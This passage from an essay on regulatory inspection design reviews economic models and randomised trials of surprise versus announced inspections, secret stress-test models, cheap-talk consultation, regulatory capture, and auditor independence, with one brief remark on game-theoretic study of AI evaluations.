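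*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) works out the general version of this idea for policing. In its example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone in the second half commits the crime. Suppose instead that half the population has brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. The crime rate then falls from 50% to 25%. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in this example, and only gives the police a way to concentrate their checks on one group and tell people which group it is.

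Eeckhout and colleagues showed that police who want to minimise crime never need to divide people into more than two groups, one watched more closely than the other, and that sometimes a single group is best. Using two groups works only if people can't easily leave the one watched more closely. Groups based on eye colour would meet that condition. But a driver who hears about a speed check can take another road, and a restaurant chain could move its riskiest catering to a kitchen outside this week's 35.

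The same arithmetic applies to what an inspection covers. Suppose a hygiene code has ten requirements, each costing $10 to meet, and the inspector has time to check only one per visit. If she keeps her choice secret, the expected fine for ignoring any one requirement is $6, so the owner ignores all ten. If she announces her choice, he meets that one. If the code had only five requirements, the expected fine for ignoring each would be $12, and he would meet all five if she kept her choice secret.

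Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used this reasoning to conclude that schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover if those pupils find learning hard, because otherwise they would have too little reason to study anything. Learning one chapter is useful by itself, but meeting one safety requirement may not make a kitchen any safer. If hot food is safe only when staff also wash their hands, announcing a temperature check would make the kitchen comply on temperature without reducing illness.

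### Why an agency might still keep a schedule

So far the city has cared only about making restaurants comply, but it may also want to know which ones are safe, for example to publish ratings. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm that earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Quality changes from time to time, partly by chance and partly because of the firm's effort, and an inspection reveals it to everyone. Random visits are the cheapest way to keep the firm working. But the regulator learns little from a random visit soon after the last one, since quality has probably not changed. Regular reviews are better if the regulator mainly wants information.

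When both aims matter, the best plan in the model gives each firm a fixed period without visits after an inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms and puts the others into a pool from which it draws at random. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a typical case for random checks and aircraft maintenance as one for scheduled checks. The US aviation regulator requires certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Inspections in their model always reveal a firm's true quality. If a firm can instead fake quality for a day, a review whose date it knows loses much of its value.

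Scheduled checks may also suit some tasks better than others. In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) review earlier work which found that random inspections are best when the overseen party has to avoid a breakdown, and fixed ones when it has to achieve a breakthrough. A researcher who does no work will probably still have no result at the deadline, so a fixed date gives him a reason to work. Someone who neglects a boiler may expect it to fail before a distant inspection anyway, so the inspection gives him little extra reason to maintain it unless it could come tomorrow.

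In their own model, Achim and Knoepfle drop the assumption that the agency keeps its promises. If every restaurant complies, each visit costs the city money and finds nothing wrong, so the city is tempted to skip some. Under a published schedule, the owners would notice a missed visit and stop complying, so the city carries out its inspections to prevent this. Under a secret random plan, nobody can tell whether the city skipped a visit or the draw didn't call for one. Achim and Knoepfle therefore found that predictable inspections are best for an agency that can't commit itself to a plan, though random ones would cost less if it could.

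They also suggest ways for the agency to bind itself. One office could draw the inspection dates and another carry out the visits, or the agency could publish records that let outsiders check the sampling afterwards. The model also has the firm report its own violations, with a lower fine for early reports. After reporting a violation, the firm gets no inspections until it complies again. This works only because inspections continue while the firm reports that it is complying, and an inspector who caught it lying would impose the maximum fine.

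The effect of surprise depends on how predictable inspections already were. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, fitted a model to US nursing homes, where inspectors usually arrive unannounced but on a fairly regular cycle. They estimate that unpredictability adds as much effort as making inspections 10% more frequent, with very little loss of information. That gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the fivefold difference in the restaurant example, where the owner with notice knew the exact week.

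### Hiding violations, and competing with firms that do

An owner who is warned of an inspection can fake compliance. Suppose that with a day's notice he can borrow a hot tray for $4, put it where the inspector will look, and leave the rest of the food cold. He will do that instead of spending $10 to comply, so inspections on known dates will produce no real compliance, however frequent they are. If he could keep up the disguise all year for $4 a week, surprise inspections wouldn't help either. They work against disguises that take time to prepare and cost too much to maintain.

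Dechenaux and Samuel (2014), in *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off*, modelled a firm that can spend effort on avoiding punishment and a supervisor whose effort nobody can observe. More frequent inspections achieve less if the supervisor doesn't look hard. In a later paper, *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, they found that the best fine is the largest possible when inspections are unannounced but may be smaller when they are announced, presumably because a larger fine also gives a warned firm more reason to hide violations.

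*Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (2019), by Dechenaux and Samuel, extends the analysis to several firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. A restaurant that ignores the hygiene rule can sell cheaper meals and take customers from those that follow it, so its gain from cheating depends on how many rivals it has and what they do. The small model fixed that gain at $10 a week. Whether surprise produces more compliance than notice depends on the number of firms, the level of demand and the cost of complying. Raising the fine or inspecting more often can increase compliance in one range and reduce it in another.

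Dechenaux and Samuel also distinguish compliance from welfare. A regulator that counts the cost of inspections, avoidance and lost output may choose a different regime from one that only wants as many firms as possible to comply. Their results make it hard to defend a rule that inspections should always be a surprise, but an inspector can do little with them unless she can estimate demand and costs in her own industry. The small model yields a definite answer partly because it leaves out competition and disguise.

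### Keeping the marking scheme secret

Regulators can announce the date of a test and still keep the scoring method secret. The US Federal Reserve has had to decide whether to do this in its stress tests, which estimate whether banks would have enough capital in a crisis. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) studied whether a regulator should reveal the model it uses.

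In their set-up, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis. The regulator has only a rough forecast from its own model, and passes the bank if the forecast is above a threshold. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and bears some extra cost, such as a fall in its share price. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from that choice only if the asset would perform well enough in a crisis.

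An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Three banks are each considering a different loan portfolio: a good one worth 4 to society, a fair one worth 3, and a bad one worth −3. The regulator's model would pass the good portfolio 90% of the time, the fair one 60% and the bad one 30%. A bank gains 3 if it invests and its portfolio passes.

If the regulator reveals its forecast, each bank invests whenever it sees that it will pass, including the bad bank, which is gaming the test. Society's expected benefit from the three portfolios is 0.9 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 3, or 4.5. If the forecast is secret and a bank loses 3 by failing, investing is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is at least one half. The bad bank then stays out, and the benefit rises to 5.4. But if a bank loses 6 by failing, it needs a two-thirds chance of passing. The fair bank, whose chance is 0.6, then stays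 out too, and the benefit falls to 3.6, less than with full disclosure.

Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to choose the pass mark can always avoid this result by keeping the model secret and making the test easier. Suppose that a lower mark raises the chances of passing to 95%, 75% and 50%. The fair bank now invests, the bad one still doesn't, and the benefit is 6.05. Revealing the forecast under the easier test would yield only 4.55. A regulator that can set the mark freely therefore does better to reveal nothing than to reveal everything.

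Secrecy doesn't always beat partial disclosure. If the mark is the original one and a bank loses only 1 by failing, a one-in-four chance of passing is enough to make investing worthwhile. Under secrecy all three banks then invest, and the benefit is 4.5, the same as with disclosure. The regulator could instead tell a bank when its forecast is very high and otherwise say nothing. If forecasts are very high for half of good portfolios, 20% of fair ones and 8% of bad ones, silence is a bad sign. A bad bank that hears nothing has only a 24% chance of passing, so it stays out, while the other two still invest. The benefit rises to 5.16. The drawback is that a bad bank that gets the good news knows it is safe and invests.

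A regulator might stop bad banks by raising the pass mark instead, but that would also fail many good portfolios. Leitner and Williams therefore find that some disclosure can be best even when the regulator sets the mark freely, particularly if banks have a strong appetite for risk or a shortage of capital would do limited damage.

Their case for secrecy weakens when banks differ. The regulator may have to use one pass mark for all of them, and a mark low enough to reassure a cautious bank may not restrain a reckless one. If the banks are different enough, full disclosure is better than secrecy. The regulator also has to keep its promises, because the best policy sometimes requires it to fail a bank even when its own forecast suggests that the investment is worthwhile. The model covers only a single test, whereas a bank that is tested every year can learn something about a secret marking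 scheme from its past results.

The trade-off probably carries over to other hidden tests, including tests of AI systems, but the details may not. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for more game-theoretic work on AI evaluations, but warns that a game-theoretic model that leaves out something important can mislead people who take it at face value. It recommends using these models to examine the argument that a particular test shows a system is safe. That seems more realistic than using them to find one best disclosure policy.

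### Advice from an interested party

An overseer may want to ask the overseen party for advice before it writes a rule or sets a pass mark. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how much someone can learn from an adviser who knows more but wants something slightly different. Economists call such advice cheap talk because the adviser faces no direct penalty for exaggerating and the listener can't check the claims.

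Suppose restaurants need between 0 and 100 days to adapt to a new rule, with every length equally likely, and only the restaurants know the true figure. The city wants a deadline that exactly matches the need, while the restaurants want five days more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual deadline and the one it prefers, so missing by ten days is four times as bad as missing by five.

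The restaurants can't simply report the number. If the city believed them, they would add five days. If the city then subtracted five, they would add ten. Crawford and Sobel showed that only a vaguer kind of report survives, in which the adviser says which of several ranges the truth lies in. Let *b* be the gap between the two sides' aims as a share of the whole range. *N* different messages are possible only if

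2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

Here *b* is 0.05. Three messages give 0.6, which is below 1, and four give 1.2, so the restaurants can credibly use at most three. They can say that they need under 13 days, between 13 and 47, or more than 47. The city then sets the deadline at the middle of the range they report, which is about 7, 30 or 73 days.

These ranges keep the restaurants honest because exaggerating would get them far more time than they want. Suppose they need 40 days and would like 45. If they tell the truth, they get 30 days, which is 15 fewer than they would like, but if they claim to be in the top range, they get 73, which is 28 too many. The ranges get wider towards the top because the restaurants always want to overstate their need, so a claim to need a long time has to be vaguer to be believed.

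If the restaurants wanted 25 extra days, *b* would be 0.25. For two messages, the formula would then give exactly 1, but the result must be below 1, so only one message is possible. The restaurants would say the same thing whatever they needed, and the city would set a deadline of 50 days, as it would have without asking. The formula gives only the maximum number of messages. Even when it allows more than one, the restaurants may convey nothing, because a city that expects only lobbying will ignore what it hears, and restaurants that expect to be ignored have no reason to say anything useful.

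Advice helps a lot when the gap is small. With three messages, the city's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 29 days to about 13. But in this model, letting the restaurants choose the deadline themselves would work even better, because the error would always be five days. Even with a gap of 25 days, letting them choose would be slightly better than setting the deadline without information.

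That is a reason to consider delegating minor matters, such as a deadline, where both sides want nearly the same thing, but it is a poor reason to let companies write safety rules. The calculation assumes that the city knows how far the restaurants' aims differ from its own, and that this gap is the same whatever the truth is. If the city guesses that the gap is five days when it is really 60, delegating would be a serious mistake. The gap may also be much larger on some questions, such as whether the rule is needed at all, than on others.

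Real consultation is often more informative than cheap talk. The city can ask for invoices, visit a kitchen or punish false statements, and each makes a detailed answer easier to believe. It can also consult other parties. Lu (2017) studied a version with several advisers and found that it helps to consult people with small biases in opposite directions. The restaurants want a slightly later deadline than the city does, and a diners' association might want a slightly earlier one. In Lu's model, however, the advisers may observe the truth with a little error, and even several together don't reveal everything.

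### Capture as a bargain

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the overseer wants the right answer and lacks only information. Theories of capture don't assume that the overseer wants the right answer. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that politicians supply regulation in return for votes and money, much as firms supply goods. Industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors or prop up prices.

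A small industry can beat a large public because each of its members has more at stake. Suppose that weakening a hygiene rule would gain each of 50 restaurants $3,000 and cost each of 100,000 diners $2. Diners would lose $200,000 and restaurants would gain only $150,000. But if studying the proposal and attending a hearing takes $100 worth of time, going is worthwhile only for the restaurants. An open invitation to comment would then draw mainly restaurant owners.

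Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, and farmers who used trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks. This fits the theory, but those states may also have set higher limits because they had more to gain from heavier trucks. The theory does not easily explain why legislatures sometimes impose costly rules on well-organised industries, and it treats the regulator as doing little more than passing on political pressure.

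Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled that channel in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). The model includes a legislature that wants to serve the public, a company that knows its own costs, and an agency between them. The agency sometimes finds proof that the company's costs are low, which it can hide but can't forge. If the agency hides the proof, the company keeps charging prices based on high costs, so it is willing to pay the agency for its silence.

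Suppose a water company says a safety upgrade will cost $1 million, and the legislature lets it recover that amount from customers. The true cost is $400,000, so the company would keep $600,000. An official finds proof of the true cost, and reporting it would be worth $200,000 to her in pay and promotion. The company can't give her cash, but it can offer favours such as a later job, which are worth half as much to her as they cost the company. It would therefore have to spend $400,000 to keep her quiet, and it will, because it has $600,000 at stake.

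The legislature can respond by rewarding officials more for what they uncover. If reporting were worth more than $300,000 to the official, buying her silence would cost the company more than it stood to keep. The legislature could also reduce the stake, for instance by letting the company recover only $700,000 unless it proves higher costs. That would leave the company $300,000 to protect, too little to make a bribe worthwhile. But a company whose upgrade really costs $1 million, and which can't prove it, may do only part of the work. More generally, Laffont and Tirole argue that the danger of capture depends on how much the company gains from what the legislature doesn't know. Cutting off consultation wouldn't stop the official from hiding the proof, and could leave the legislature knowing even less.

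The model assumes that the legislature means well, which Stigler would have doubted, and that officials knowingly trade silence for favours. It doesn't cover an official who has come to see the world as the company does and sincerely thinks the proof is unimportant. Rewards for reporting won't help much if she doesn't recognise that what she has found matters.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a different remedy, meant to keep the cooperation that makes consultation useful. An inspector who deals with the same company for years can overlook a small slip in return for a quick repair, and both sides do better than if she punished every slip. But the long relationship also makes it easier for them to strike a corrupt deal. Rotating inspectors or taking away their discretion would prevent some corruption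 but destroy much of the cooperation.

Their answer, which they called tripartism, was to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, joins its negotiations with the company, and can take the company to court if the regulator won't. In the water company's case, a customers' association would see the same proof as the official. If silencing the association also cost $400,000, the company would have to spend $800,000 to protect $600,000, and the deal would fall through. The association might also lack the official's reasons for taking the company's view.

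The remedy fails if the group is easy to win over or can't understand what it reads. Ayres and Braithwaite would let groups compete for the seat, so that a rival could expose and replace one that had grown too close to the industry. They also worried about groups that want punishment regardless of the consequences. Such a group might have blocked the city's switch from heated cabinets to thermometers, even though diners would have been just as safe with thermometers.

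Sharing everything with a third party also lets more people leak it, which matters most for the dates of surprise inspections. The diners' association can use cost figures, draft rules and completed inspection reports to judge whether officials are too lenient, so the city doesn't need to tell it about visits in advance. If the association gets the full list of planned visits afterwards, it can also check whether the inspector made them.

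## Randomised trials of inspections and audits

The models differ on advance notice because they are based on different assumptions about the consequences of a bad inspection and how easily a warned owner can hide problems. Randomised trials can test some of these assumptions in the field.

### Surprise visits to Danish hospitals

IKAS, Denmark's institute for accrediting health care, has inspected all the country's public hospitals against national standards since 2010. It visited each hospital every three years, with a further visit about halfway through, and announced the dates beforehand. Doctors complained that preparing took time away from patients. Critics also argued that announced visits didn't show inspectors how hospitals ordinarily worked. IKAS therefore paid for a nationwide trial to help it decide whether to stop announcing the dates.

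*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of a randomised trial. IKAS invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part. A lottery gave 12 of them unannounced visits and 11 announced ones. On each visit, a doctor and a nurse spent two days on the wards and met the hospital's managers on the third day. They rated each ward they visited on 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly and reacted to test results in time.

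*Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers disguised the inspection dates, since hospitals that knew they were due for a surprise inspection might have started preparing at once. All 23 hospitals received a date for the managers' meeting, which normally comes straight after an inspection, so they could work out that the inspectors would arrive two days before the meeting. In the announced group, the inspectors arrived on that date, and IKAS contacted the hospitals a week ahead to settle practical details, such as who would show the inspectors around. In the unannounced group, the inspectors arrived about three months early.

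Across 16,202 usable ratings, hospitals given notice of the inspection fully met the standard in 96.5% of cases, and hospitals inspected by surprise did so in 96.0%. After adjusting for differences between indicators, Ehlers and colleagues estimated that hospitals inspected by surprise did 0.6 percentage points worse (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better). Hospitals must fully meet eight patient-safety standards to be accredited. Every hospital fully met two of these, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on the other six.

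The researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of five points, and the interval rules out one that large. But hospitals given notice fell short in only 3.5% of cases, so a gap of 2.5 points, which the trial can't exclude, would mean that unannounced inspectors find about 70% more failures. The trial is also less precise than the number of ratings suggests. Ratings from the same hospital had a correlation of 0.11, not the 0.01 the researchers had assumed, so the trial is closer to a comparison of 23 hospitals than of 16,000 independent ratings.

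### Why the hospitals had little reason to prepare

A more serious problem is that a bad result had almost no consequences. To get hospitals to take part, IKAS agreed not to publish the results or use them to decide accreditation. Managers who expected no penalty or publicity could reasonably have chosen not to prepare for announced visits. Inspectors would then have seen ordinary work in both groups, and the ratings would have matched even if hospitals prepare extensively for visits with consequences.

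Before they had results, Simonsen and colleagues warned that the announced group might not prepare, or might not believe the dates, and that the trial would then underestimate the effect of surprise. Ehlers and colleagues add that Danish politicians take a strong interest in accreditation results, which gave managers some reason to care. The researchers could not confirm rumours that hospitals had agreed to do nothing, but managers would hardly need an agreement to skip work that brought them no benefit.

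Even an ordinary Danish inspection carries fairly low stakes. IKAS publishes the details online, but a poor result brings no formal financial penalty. A hospital that could lose its licence or funding would have much more to gain from performing well on the day. PSNet's *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), a short notice on a US government patient-safety site, repeats the conclusion that unannounced visits are no better at detecting problems, but omits that the trial's inspection results had no consequences. An official who read only that notice could easily apply the finding to a system with heavy penalties.

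The disguise also limited what the trial could test. Hospitals in the surprise group believed they knew the inspection date, so they had no reason to keep their standards up all year. The trial therefore compared what inspectors find with and without warning, but didn't test whether the threat of surprise makes hospitals behave better in the meantime, which was the main advantage of surprise in the restaurant model. Some hospitals may also have begun preparing before the early visits, since they had known for months that inspectors were coming.

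Simonsen and colleagues describe an earlier Australian study that gave organisations two days' notice of an inspection and compared the results with their previous inspection, for which they had much longer notice. The organisations did somewhat worse at short notice. The study had no randomised control group, so they could have got worse for other reasons, but it gives some reason to doubt that the Danish result holds generally.

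Hospital managers and staff reacted well to the unannounced visits in the Danish trial, and inspectors reported no shortage of the right people or documents. This answers one practical objection to surprise inspections, because agencies often say they have to give notice so that both will be available.

### Announced visits to restaurants in Salt Lake County

In 2010 the health department in Salt Lake County, Utah, tested whether announcing its restaurant inspections, which were normally unannounced, would reduce violations. The National Environmental Health Association's *Examination of the Association Between Announced Restaurant Inspections and Inspection Scores* (2011), a conference abstract, describes a pilot with 122 restaurants. A lottery assigned 63 to announced inspections and 59 to unannounced ones, and inspectors visited each restaurant four times. The researchers counted the five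 types of serious violation that inspectors cited most often: poor personal hygiene, food at the wrong temperature, dirty equipment, failure to prevent cross-contamination, and sanitiser of the wrong strength.

In the announced group, the odds of a hygiene violation fell by 89% (odds ratio 0.11) and the odds of an equipment violation fell by 81% (odds ratio 0.19). To use an invented example, if inspectors had found a hygiene violation on 40% of visits before the change, an odds ratio of 0.11 would bring that down to about 7%. The other three violations showed no significant improvement. Testing five outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, but the hygiene and equipment results were strong enough to remain significant after correcting for this.

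The control group showed no significant change in any of the five, but the odds ratios appear to compare each group with its own earlier record, not with the other group. With only 59 restaurants, the control group could have improved noticeably without the change reaching significance. The effect on hygiene is large enough that it would probably still appear in a direct comparison of the two groups, but its size is uncertain.

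Salt Lake restaurants had much more reason to prepare than Danish hospitals did. According to the Salt Lake Valley Health Department's *2012 Samuel J. Crumbine Award Application* (2012), the department had put every inspection result online since April 2009, listing each violation and a ranking of one to four stars. Soon after the website opened, executives of two large restaurant chains asked to meet officials to discuss how to do well in inspections. Restaurants with serious violations paid $100 for a follow-up visit, and the department could close a kitchen that posed an immediate danger.

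The drop in violations could reflect gaming or lasting improvement. Owners could easily have cleaned their equipment and reminded the cooks to wash their hands just for the visit. But advance notice can also help owners learn. They can make sure the manager is there, read the rules beforehand, and find faults and fix them for good.

Choosing between these explanations depends partly on whether the later visits were also announced, which isn't clear from the abstract. Fewer violations at announced visits would fit both explanations, but fewer at an unannounced last visit would mean the improvement had outlasted the preparation.

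The pattern of violations is only weak evidence of whether restaurants learned to run safer kitchens or just tidied up for the inspector. Violations for sanitiser strength should have become rarer in either case, since a warned cook can check it in a minute and a restaurant that had learned to run a safer kitchen should also have improved on it. They didn't fall significantly. The health department concluded that announced inspections help with violations involving the physical facility, while bad habits need training. That fits the cleaner equipment but not the larger fall in hygiene violations, which seem to be mostly a matter of habit.

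The results also depended on the inspector. Inspectors who had been through a federal standardisation programme were twice as likely as the others to cite food at the wrong temperature, and about half as likely to cite dirty equipment. The analysis adjusted for this difference. But an inspector who has made an appointment presumably knows the visit is announced, and may treat it more as a lesson than as a check.

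*Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* describes a programme that alternated announced and unannounced visits to the same restaurants, without random assignment. If an agency added random assignment, this design could distinguish lasting change from preparation for an announced visit.

### Fish sellers who learned the schedule

Chile bans fishing for hake for part of the year, but market vendors go on selling it, so they have something to hide from inspectors. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a trial that randomised how vendors were audited. Mystery shoppers checked every day whether vendors were selling illegal fish, so the researchers knew what vendors did when no inspector was present.

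Audits on a predictable schedule worked less well than unpredictable ones. Vendors learned when to expect a visit. To avoid fines, they hid or froze the illegal hake, according to the Cato Institute's research summary *Slippery Fish*. More frequent visits also backfired, apparently because vendors worked out the inspectors' routine sooner. J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* reports that infrequent, unpredictable visits were the most cost-effective strategy, and that the national fish service later made its enforcement less predictable.

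Nobody told these vendors the date of a visit, so the trial strictly tested predictability, not advance notice. But predictability has much the same effect as notice once a vendor has worked out the schedule. An agency that keeps its dates secret but always comes on Tuesdays may be giving notice unintentionally. In the restaurant model, more visits never reduced compliance, because the owner already knew everything about the inspection plan except the secret dates. The Chilean vendors had to work out the plan, and each extra visit gave them more information about it.

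### Auditors that the factory doesn't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested whether factories should control who audits them. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose a client.

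Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. Their sample was 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

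1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced.
4. In the second year they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

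Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also carried out back-checks at a sample of factories under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. The most striking figures are for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors chosen by the factories reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. A reading slightly under the limit satisfies the law and is less likely to attract attention than a surprisingly low one.

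Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The changes cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic matter in waste water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

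Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off power or water, in over 70% of its actions against factories at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against factories at less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed conduct where the regulator was likely to act on them. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. They argue that those readings are real, because those factories had long records of violations.

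### What the audit experiment tests

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance in both groups, so notice can't explain the difference between them. The groups differed in how much control the factory had over its auditor. Under the old system, a factory could choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency, pay only for a favourable report and switch to another firm next time. That goes beyond consultation as defined here, since the factory was in effect helping to decide the finding.

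The experiment provides some indirect evidence about notice. A factory that knew the audit date could have run its pollution controls properly that day and switched them off afterwards. An honest auditor would then record a low reading and the unannounced engineers a high one a few days later, which would look the same as a false report. But under the new system, auditors reported compliance only about five percentage points more often than the engineers found it, so cleaning up for the day probably can't account for much of the 29-point gap under the old system. Factories with lenient auditors may have had no need to clean up, though, and might have learned to do so if the new system had lasted longer than two years.

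Because the researchers made the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed. One result suggests that the bonus for accuracy mattered. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system jumped when the bonus began, with no similar jump at other factories. Copying only the central pool would be risky, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks could still take money from the factory. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per factory and reduced pollution damage by about $7,300, though the second figure depends on uncertain assumptions about the harm pollution does.

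None of these changes stopped auditors from consulting the factories. An auditor could still ask a plant manager how the treatment tanks worked, and the audit report still included advice on controlling pollution. The factory lost only the power to choose, pay and dismiss its auditor. The same distinction between consulting a company and letting it control its auditor applies wherever companies hire their own auditors, as in financial auditing and some outside audits of AI companies.

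### Comparing the trials

| Trial | What the lottery changed | What a bad result could bring | Who measured the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | Whether the hospital knew the date | No formal consequence, no publicity | The inspectors on the visit itself |
| Salt Lake restaurants | Whether the department announced visits | Poor ranking online, $100 fee, closure | The inspectors on the visit itself |
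| Chilean fish vendors | How predictable and frequent visits were | Fines | Mystery shoppers |
| Gujarat factories | Who chose and paid the auditor, plus back-checks and accuracy pay | Closure, loss of power or water | Independent engineers |

The Danish and Salt Lake results seem to conflict, since notice made no clear difference in the Danish trial but was associated with far fewer violations in Salt Lake. Stakes could explain this, because the restaurants were publicly ranked and so had more reason to act on a warning than the hospitals, which had nothing to lose. However, the trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this. For example, the Danish hospitals already met nearly every standard, so they had little room to look better when warned.

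In both of these trials, researchers also measured conduct through the same kind of visit that they announced to some kitchens and not to others. A low count of violations on an announced visit could mean that the kitchen was safer or that staff had prepared for the inspection. The studies using mystery shoppers in Chile and engineers in Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring conduct separately from the official check. Their results therefore deserve more weight on whether oversight changed what people did.

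None of the four trials tested whether an oversight body should ask the overseen party for its views on a rule or a finding. The Vietnamese trial of invitations to comment came closer. These four bear mainly on how to gather evidence, but an agency that wants to help restaurants prepare could use a similar trial to find out whether its help lasts. It could announce visits to a randomly chosen half of its restaurants, keep the usual penalties, and send different inspectors to both halves without warning a month or two later. If the restaurants given notice still had cleaner kitchens, the agency would have good grounds for announcing some of its visits. If the difference had disappeared, it would know that the owners had only prepared for the announced visit.

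## What inspection records show about advance notice

Few agencies randomly choose which premises to warn before an inspection, but many keep years of inspection records. Some of these records contain natural experiments, in which something other than the inspectors' suspicions determined who knew about an inspection in advance.

Suppose a city inspector visits a food court with six restaurants. She starts with the noodle bar, and by the time she leaves its kitchen, the other five know she is there. If the noodle bar comes first on some visits and fourth on others, a researcher can compare its results with and without an hour's warning. Comparing different restaurants could mislead, because the ones inspectors usually visit first may be dirtier. The noodle bar comparison isolates the effect of the warning only if nothing else that affects the results changes with the order. It would fail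 if, for example, the inspector started with whichever kitchen had recently drawn complaints.

### Restaurants that see the inspector coming

The economist Matthew Makofske has studied buildings shared by several food businesses in Los Angeles and Las Vegas. Los Angeles County inspects food businesses one to three times a year without announcing the date, and most of them must display the resulting letter grade in the window. The county inspects a sushi bar more often than a shop that sells packaged snacks, so an inspector sometimes visits a building for one business and sometimes for several. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) uses 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses to compare each business's results on days when it was the only one inspected in its building with its results on days when it was one of several.

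Inspectors found 7.75% more violations when they inspected a business on its own, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. Serious violations are rare, so the 16.3% increase amounts to about one extra for every 36 inspections, and the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 2% to 30%. The records give only the date of each inspection, so when there were several on one day, Makofske couldn't tell which business the inspector had visited first. That business had no warning either, so counting it with the warned ones probably makes his estimates too low.

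The Las Vegas records include starting times, which solves this problem. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) found that restaurants inspected first on a visit received 46% more demerits, or penalty points, than restaurants inspected later. Much of that gap came from differences between the restaurants, and it shrank to 21% when he compared each of 1,312 restaurants only with itself. Inspectors also cited restaurants for 31% more critical violations, those most directly linked to foodborne illness, when inspecting them first.

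On average, the later inspections began 84 minutes after the inspector arrived. That is long enough to remind the cooks to wash their hands, but not to mend the plumbing or get rid of mice. Makofske therefore separated faults that staff could correct on the spot from those they couldn't. Inspectors found 26% more procedural lapses, such as unwashed hands, in restaurants they visited first, but only 5% more of the slow-to-fix faults, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If inspectors had grown tired and careless during the visit, they would probably have missed more faults of both kinds. The overall gap also stayed about the same when he limited the later inspections to those that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift.

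Nobody recorded whether staff in the later restaurants knew that an inspector was in the building. If many didn't, the effect on those who did must be larger than 21%. The study measures only what restaurants can hide after a short warning, and can't show whether they would become more careless if they always had one.

Given these results, an agency that inspects a business more often after a bad result may concentrate on restaurants that rarely get a warning and overlook worse ones that do. Las Vegas occasionally sent several inspectors to a large building to start in different kitchens at the same time. This gives more restaurants a surprise inspection without separate trips.

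### Inspections by appointment in Maricopa County

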